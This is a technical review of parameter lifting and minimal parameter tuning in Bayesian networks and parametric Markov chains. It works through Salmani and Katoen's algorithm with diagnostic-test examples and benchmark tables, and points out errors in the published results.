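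Suppose a pregnant cow takes the same urine test twice, and we want the probability that exactly one result is positive. This is 2p(1 − p). If p lies between 0.26 and 0.46, the true range is 0.3848 to 0.4968.

Lifting allows p to differ between the two tests, and even to depend on the first result. It gets the highest probability by using 0.46 for the first test. After a negative result it uses 0.26, which makes a positive second result more likely, and after a positive result it uses 0.46. The upper bound is 0.46 · 0.74 + 0.54 · 0.46 = 0.5888. The opposite choices give a lower bound of 0.3328.

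These bounds are correct but too wide to decide whether the probability is always at most 0.55. Splitting the interval at 0.36 and repeating the calculation gives upper bounds of 0.4968 for the lower half and 0.5428 for the upper half, so the constraint holds for the whole interval.

The full algorithm repeats this over the parameter space. It tests some sample points to find promising boxes, uses lifting to classify each box as accepting or rejecting, and splits the boxes it cannot decide. A finite set of boxes cannot match a curved boundary exactly, so the user chooses a coverage factor, the fraction of the total volume that the algorithm must classify before it stops. With a coverage factor of 0.99, at most 1% of the volume remains undecided. Classifying the entire space as rejecting proves that the constraint has no solution, which a failed search could not do.

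### Comparing two probabilities

Lifting also works for constraints on a ratio. Suppose the farmer wants two positive results to be at least nine times as likely as two negative ones when the cow is pregnant. This requires (1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 9pq. The current tests give a ratio of about 4.8.

For a required ratio λ, the software computes lower and upper bounds, L and U, for the numerator and the denominator separately:

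- If L(numerator) ≥ λ · U(denominator), the region is accepting.
- If U(numerator) ≤ λ · L(denominator), the region is rejecting.
- Otherwise, the software splits the region.

For p between 0.2 and 0.3 and q between 0.1 and 0.2, the numerator is at least 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.56 and the denominator at most 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06. Since 0.56 is more than 9 · 0.06 = 0.54, every pair in this box meets the farmer's requirement. For a constraint on a difference, the software adds λ to the second probability instead of multiplying that probability by λ.

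The rejecting test above comes from the JAIR version. The 2021 paper has L(numerator) ≤ λ · U(denominator), which would reject nearly every region the first test did not accept, including regions full of solutions. Even the corrected test should, strictly speaking, use "<", because a ratio of exactly λ satisfies the constraint.

### How many parameters a map can have

Salmani and Katoen used lifting to make a detailed map of the parameter space of alarm, a patient-monitoring network, with two parameters appearing in 26 rows across three of its tables. The map covered 99% of the space and showed a curved boundary that simple limits on each parameter could not describe.

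Eight parameters were much harder, even though they were all in a single table. These are some of the results for Salmani and Katoen's run on win95pts:

| Coverage | Accepting | Rejecting | Boxes checked | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 32,896 | 0.4 s | 95 MB |
| 60% | 7.02% | 52.98% | 4,264,621 | 49.5 s | 6,085 MB |
| 64% | 9.64% | 54.36% | 5,968,531 | 71.1 s | 8,140 MB |
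| 65% | 9.93% | 55.07% | 33,408,826 | 780.6 s | 10,991 MB |

The last percentage point required more than 27 million additional boxes and took eleven times as long. Splitting every side of an eight-dimensional box in half produces 256 smaller boxes, so another round of splitting takes much more computation. Progress on hepar2 and hailfinder stalled similarly at 74% and 85%.

Salmani and Katoen conclude that partitioning works well for up to about ten parameters. That seems generous, because a third of the space for win95pts was still undecided after 13 minutes. The partial map was still useful, since by 52% coverage its accepting part included the solution that SamIam suggested for the same problem.

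### Better bounds

Heck and colleagues have since improved the bounds. They replace the Markov decision process with an interval Markov chain, in which each transition probability can lie anywhere in a given interval. On its own, this change made lifting slower by a factor of 1.46 on average. But it also allows any polynomial as a transition probability, which lets them simplify the chain before lifting.

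Their "big-step" transformation combines successive uses of the same parameter into one transition. In the repeated urine test example, the chain would move directly to "exactly one positive" with probability 2p(1 − p). The bounds would then be the true range, 0.3848 to 0.4968, and the software could confirm the limit of 0.55 without splitting the interval.

The benefits vary widely. With the transformation, the software handled one model with 100 parameters in about a second using a single box, but without it the software failed on a version with five parameters. On one circuit model, however, the transformation increased the running time from about 2 seconds to 519.

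The only Bayesian network in the tests was alarm, with two parameters. The transformation reduced the number of boxes from 69 to 5 when the parameters could range from 0 to 1, but only from 89 to 85 when they ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Each run took less than a tenth of a second with or without the transformation. These results are little evidence of how it would perform on larger networks, where even with tighter bounds, boxes would still have to be fitted to a curved boundary in many dimensions.

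*Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (2025) describes another approach, which shrinks the chain by merging equivalent states before lifting. The chains became much smaller, but lifting times changed on only some of the benchmarks.

Researchers are also extending region checks to other models. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) covers continuous-time systems with deadlines. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) uses mathematical certificates to classify boxes. Like lifting, its method stops when the classified boxes cover a chosen share of the volume.

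Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, accept a weaker guarantee to get a simpler result. They compute the answer at a random sample of parameter values and fit a polynomial to the results. At a chosen confidence level, the polynomial is within a known margin of the true answer for all but a small fraction of the parameter space. The method does not identify where the exceptions are, whereas a box that lifting accepts contains none.

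## Finding the smallest change that satisfies a constraint

A farmer who already uses two tests may want to know how small an improvement in them would be enough. Keeping the probability of pregnancy after two negative results to at most 1/5 requires pq ≤ 0.0298, where p is the urine test's miss rate, now 0.36, and q is the blood test's, now 0.27. If only the urine test changes, p has to fall by 0.250 to 0.110. If only the blood test changes, q has to fall by 0.187 to 0.0827. Changing both tests allows a slightly smaller change, to p = 0.305 and q = 0.0976, which is a straight-line distance of 0.181 from the present values.

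Salmani and Katoen addressed this problem in their 2023 IJCAI paper, for any network, constraint and choice of table entries that may change. The same search can test how robust a conclusion is, since the smallest change that overturns the conclusion shows how much error in the tables it can tolerate. *Paper at IJCAI 2023*, a news item from Katoen's group at RWTH Aachen, describes the algorithm as a way to estimate a network's sensitivity to small perturbations.

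### Two measures of distance

Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes. It is quick to compute, but it is the same for a change from 0.01 to 0.02 as for one from 0.50 to 0.51, although the first doubles the probability.

Chan-Darwiche distance compares the whole probability distributions instead. For each complete assignment w of values to the variables, divide its new probability by its old one. The distance is

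CD = ln(largest ratio) − ln(smallest ratio)

If this distance is d, the odds of any hypothesis given any evidence change by a factor of at most eᵈ. The farmer can therefore limit how much a change affects the answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

In the cow example, the smallest change depends on which distance is used. Improving only the blood test multiplies the probability of "pregnant, blood test negative" by 0.306 and that of "pregnant, blood test positive" by 1.257, so the Chan-Darwiche distance is ln(1.257/0.306), or about 1.41. No query's odds change by more than a factor of about 4.1. The point nearest in a straight line has a Chan-Darwiche distance of 1.48, and improving only the urine test gives 1.51. By this measure, the smallest change is to improve the blood test and leave the urine test as it is.

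Spreading a change over several entries works better when they are in the same table. Chan and Darwiche (2012) showed in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, first presented in 2004, that for yes/no variables the distance is then the largest change in log-odds in any one row. Their example is another pregnancy network, where the probability of pregnancy has to rise from 90% to at least 95%. Lowering the blood test's false-positive rate from 10% to 5% achieves this at a distance of about 0.75. Lowering it to 5.8% and also lowering the false-negative rate from 30% to 19.1% achieves it at about 0.59.

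### The rest of the row

The entries in a row must add up to 1 after a change. In a row of two entries, one rises by as much as the other falls. In longer rows, Salmani and Katoen use linear proportional co-variation, which keeps the other entries in proportion to one another. If an entry changes from θ to x, every other entry in its row is multiplied by (1 − x)/(1 − θ). For example, if the first entry in the row 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 rises to 0.6, the others become 0.24 and 0.16.

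The rule is standard. *BayesL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2025) uses it in a query language for Bayesian networks that lets users ask what would follow if one table entry had a different value. For changes within a single table, the rule also gives the smallest possible Chan-Darwiche distance.

Entries of zero stay as they are. In the preprint of the IJCAI paper, Salmani and Katoen explain that a zero often marks something logically impossible, and that changing a probability to or from zero makes the Chan-Darwiche distance infinite. Proportional co-variation leaves zeros unchanged, because zero times any factor is zero. Keeping zeros fixed also meets a requirement of the original form of parameter lifting, that no transition appears or disappears within a box. Heck and colleagues later removed this restriction.

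### How hard the problem is

Kwisthout and van der Gaag proved in *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* (2012, first presented in 2008) that tuning is NP^PP-complete, with or without a limit on the size of the change. A computer could quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in this class if it got instant answers to questions such as threshold inference. Tuning thus adds the difficulty of finding the right values to that of inference.

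The first difficulty remains even when the network is simple. On polytrees, where at most one path connects any two variables, inference is easy if the number of parents is limited, but tuning is still NP-complete. Restricting the changes to a few tables whose variables have few parents makes tuning PP-complete, which is as hard as inference. Kwisthout and van der Gaag conclude that tuning is tractable only if inference is easy and the parameters are few.

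### Growing a box

Salmani and Katoen's algorithm starts near the original values and works outwards:

1. Draw a small box around the original values.
2. Use parameter lifting to divide it into accepting, rejecting and undecided pieces, stopping at the chosen coverage factor.
3. If no piece is accepting, double the size of the box and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, find the point of each accepting piece that is nearest to the original values, and return the nearest of these points.

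The last step is easy because the pieces are boxes. Each parameter keeps its original value if that value lies within the piece's interval, and otherwise moves to the nearer endpoint. In step 3 the algorithm searches the old box again along with the new area, because the best solution may change one parameter a lot and another very little. Repeating the search adds little computation, since a single check is often enough to reject a small box.

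Step 4 can miss the nearest solution even at full coverage, because a solution in a corner of the box can be further away than one just outside a side. Suppose the box around the cow tests extends 0.14 in each direction. The nearest solution inside it is p = 0.229, q = 0.13, at a distance of 0.192. Changing only the blood test gives a solution at a distance of 0.187, and the nearest solution overall is at 0.181, but both are outside the box. With the paper's settings, the boxes for this network happen to have sizes that avoid the problem. A general remedy would be to search one more box, extending in each direction by the distance of the solution already found.

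The box for Chan-Darwiche distance has another flaw. To keep the distance below ε, the algorithm lets each parameter grow or shrink by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), but this does not limit the other entries in the row. With ε = 0.08, an entry of 0.95 can rise to 0.989, which lowers the other entry from 0.05 to 0.011. The distance is then about 1.5. The multi-parameter experiments report Euclidean distances, so the flaw does not affect them.

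### The COVID-19 example

The paper's worked example is a network in which 5% of people have COVID-19 and everyone takes an antigen test and a PCR test. Let p be the probability that the antigen test detects an infection with symptoms, and q the probability that the PCR test detects an infection. If both tests are positive,

Pr(no infection | both positive) = 361 / (34900pq + 8758q + 361)

The original values, p = 0.72 and q = 0.95, give 0.01109, but the requirement is at most 0.009. With 99% coverage, the algorithm finds nothing in its first box and twelve accepting pieces in its second. It returns p = 0.92075 and q = 0.97475.

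Anyone with a calculator can check this result. The published paper gives the new probability as 0.008798 and the distance as 0.0409, but the formula gives 0.00898, and 0.0409 is the square of the distance. There is also a closer solution:

| | p | q | Probability of no infection | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.01109 | 0 |
| Returned by the algorithm | 0.92075 | 0.97475 | 0.00898 | 0.202 |
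| Closer solution | 0.8892 | 0.999 | 0.0089997 | 0.176 |

The returned values meet the requirement, but they are not the smallest change, and they are further from it than the paper's problem definition allows. Under that definition, the returned point must lie within (1 − η)·√2 of the best one, where η is the coverage factor. For 99% coverage, this distance is 0.014. The returned point is 0.026 further from the original values than the closer solution is, so it must be at least 0.026 from the best point.

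### What coverage guarantees

Coverage limits how much volume stays undecided, but it doesn't limit how far the answer is from the best solution. The first box extended to about p = 0.897 and q = 1, so it already contained the closer solution. But the solutions there filled only a corner of about 0.04% of the area, and the algorithm could stop without deciding that corner. In the second box, the closer solution is in a cell next to the accepting piece that supplied the answer. The printed boundaries fit a 16-by-16 grid, so this cell is 0.39% of the area and could also stay undecided.

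With one parameter, volume is length, so an undecided region with 1% of the volume is short. With more parameters, a region with the same share of the volume can extend much further. A cube with 1% of the volume of a unit box has sides of length 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.56 in eight.

Salmani and Katoen also interpret coverage as a probability, saying that at coverage η a closer solution exists "with the probability 1 − η". But whether a closer solution exists is not random. The undecided share of the volume, 1 − η, is the probability that a point picked uniformly from the box is undecided, not the probability that the undecided part contains a closer solution. The undecided part is often very likely to contain one, because the best solution normally lies on the boundary between accepting and rejecting values, which is where the undecided pieces are.

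The algorithm produces the information needed for a guarantee. Rejecting pieces contain no solutions, so no solution in the box can be nearer than the nearest accepting or undecided piece. Reporting that distance beside the returned one would show how much smaller the change could be. It would also help with the robustness test, where a user needs to know that no smaller change overturns the conclusion.

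### Tests with one parameter

Salmani and Katoen compared their prototype, built on Storm, with Bayesserver, which finds exact minimal changes for one parameter. The prototype was faster on cancer, sachs, win95pts and several hailfinder cases. Bayesserver was about ten times faster on the others, including hepar2, because it uses the sensitivity function's simple form for a single parameter.

The two tools' answers mostly differed by at most 1 − η. At 99.99% coverage, for instance, they differed by at most 0.0001. This is good evidence that coverage measures accuracy when there is one parameter, because volume and length are then the same, but the evidence does not extend to several parameters.

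### Tests with several parameters

The larger tests used win95pts and alarm, with a limit of 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory. These are some of the results:

| Network | Parameters | Tables | Constraint | Coverage | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| win95pts | 4 | 3 | ≥ 0.25 | 80% | 0.448 | 5.2 s |
| win95pts | 4 | 3 | ≥ 0.25 | 90% | 0.424 | 30.8 s |
| win95pts | 4 | 3 | ≥ 0.25 | 95% | 0.410 | 1,128.5 s |
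| win95pts | 4 | 3 | ≥ 0.25 | 99% | – | time-out |
| win95pts | 8 | 4 | ≥ 0.115 | 80% | 0.881 | 4.5 s |
| win95pts | 8 | 4 | ≥ 0.115 or 0.11 | 90% | 0.135 | 15.9 s |
| win95pts | 8 | 4 | ≥ 0.30 | 60% | 0.881 | 809.7 s |
| win95pts | 16 | 4 | ≥ 0.35 | 10% | – | out of memory |
| alarm | 4 | 1 | ≤ 0.30 | 85% | 0.890 | 142.1 s |
| alarm | 8 | 1 | ≤ 0.30 | 20% | 0.563 | 534.6 s |
| alarm | 8 | 1 | ≤ 0.20 | 20% | 1.010 | 305.9 s |

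With four parameters on win95pts, raising coverage from 80% to 95% shortened the distance by less than a tenth and took over 200 times as long. With eight parameters, raising it from 80% to 90% seems to have cut the distance from 0.881 to 0.135, which would mean the first answer was more than six times as far away as necessary.

That comparison is doubtful, though. The threshold in the 90% run is 0.11 in the published version but 0.115 in the preprint. The same distance of 0.881, matching to ten decimal places, is also listed for the much stricter threshold of 0.30, which suggests a copying error. The algorithm found the solution for 0.115 in its second box, and with the paper's stated settings, every point in that box is within 0.18 of the original values, too close for a distance of 0.881. Some of the alarm distances also exceed this kind of limit, so the program may have used other settings.

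Salmani and Katoen also let some entries share a parameter, and report "notably smaller distances". On win95pts, the distance at 80% coverage was 0.013. Part of the reduction comes from measuring distance over parameters, not entries. If three entries share a parameter and each changes by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is 0.1. With three separate parameters, it would be 0.173.

### When no solution exists

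Impossible constraints often took the least time. For the alarm network with eight parameters and a limit of 0.001, the software took 1.9 seconds to report that no solution exists. If the best bound from lifting fails the constraint, one check rejects the whole box. Suppose the farmer keeps the blood test and can only buy urine tests that miss between 20% and 50% of pregnancies. Even the best of these urine tests leaves the probability of pregnancy at 0.31, so the software need not check the others. A constraint that only just fails takes longer, because the software has to split the box.

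The answer "infeasible" is a proof only if the software has rejected every permitted value. As published, the algorithm gives this answer whenever it finds no accepting piece in its largest box, even if some pieces are undecided. The first COVID-19 box contained solutions, but the algorithm found none at 99% coverage, so it would have wrongly answered "infeasible" if that had been its largest box. On sachs, the search also missed solutions at 90% and 99% coverage that it found at higher coverage.

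In the published pseudocode, the largest box can also leave out some permitted values. It extends 1/√n from the original values in each direction, where n is the number of parameters. This is 0.71 for two parameters but only 0.35 for eight. The boxes in the COVID-19 example are larger than the pseudocode prescribes, so the program itself may not have this problem.

### What "eight parameters" means

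Salmani and Katoen write that tuning up to eight parameters is feasible in large networks with 100 variables, and that the state of the art was one parameter. The networks in these tests have 76 and 37 variables. SamIam could already change all the rows of one table at once, as Chan and Darwiche had shown in 2004, and find the smallest change in Chan-Darwiche distance. Chan and Darwiche had also worked out a method for several tables, although the computation it needs multiplies with the size of each additional table.

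Every alarm test changed a single table. Only one row of a table applies in any given case, so the parameters never multiply each other, and the constraint has the linear form α₁Δ₁ + … + αₙΔₙ ≥ c, where Δᵢ is the change in parameter i. The coefficients αᵢ come from ordinary inference. If c is positive, the nearest solution in Euclidean distance is Δᵢ = c·αᵢ / (α₁² + … + αₙ²), as long as all the new values are valid probabilities. Solving the constraint directly suits these problems better than a search that takes minutes and leaves up to 80% of the box undecided.

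The tests on win95pts are the real advance, because their parameters appear in several tables and multiply each other. The software found values for eight parameters that meet the constraint, taking seconds for a mild threshold and 13 minutes for a strict one. But the coverage of 60% to 90% gives no useful bound on how much smaller the change could have been.
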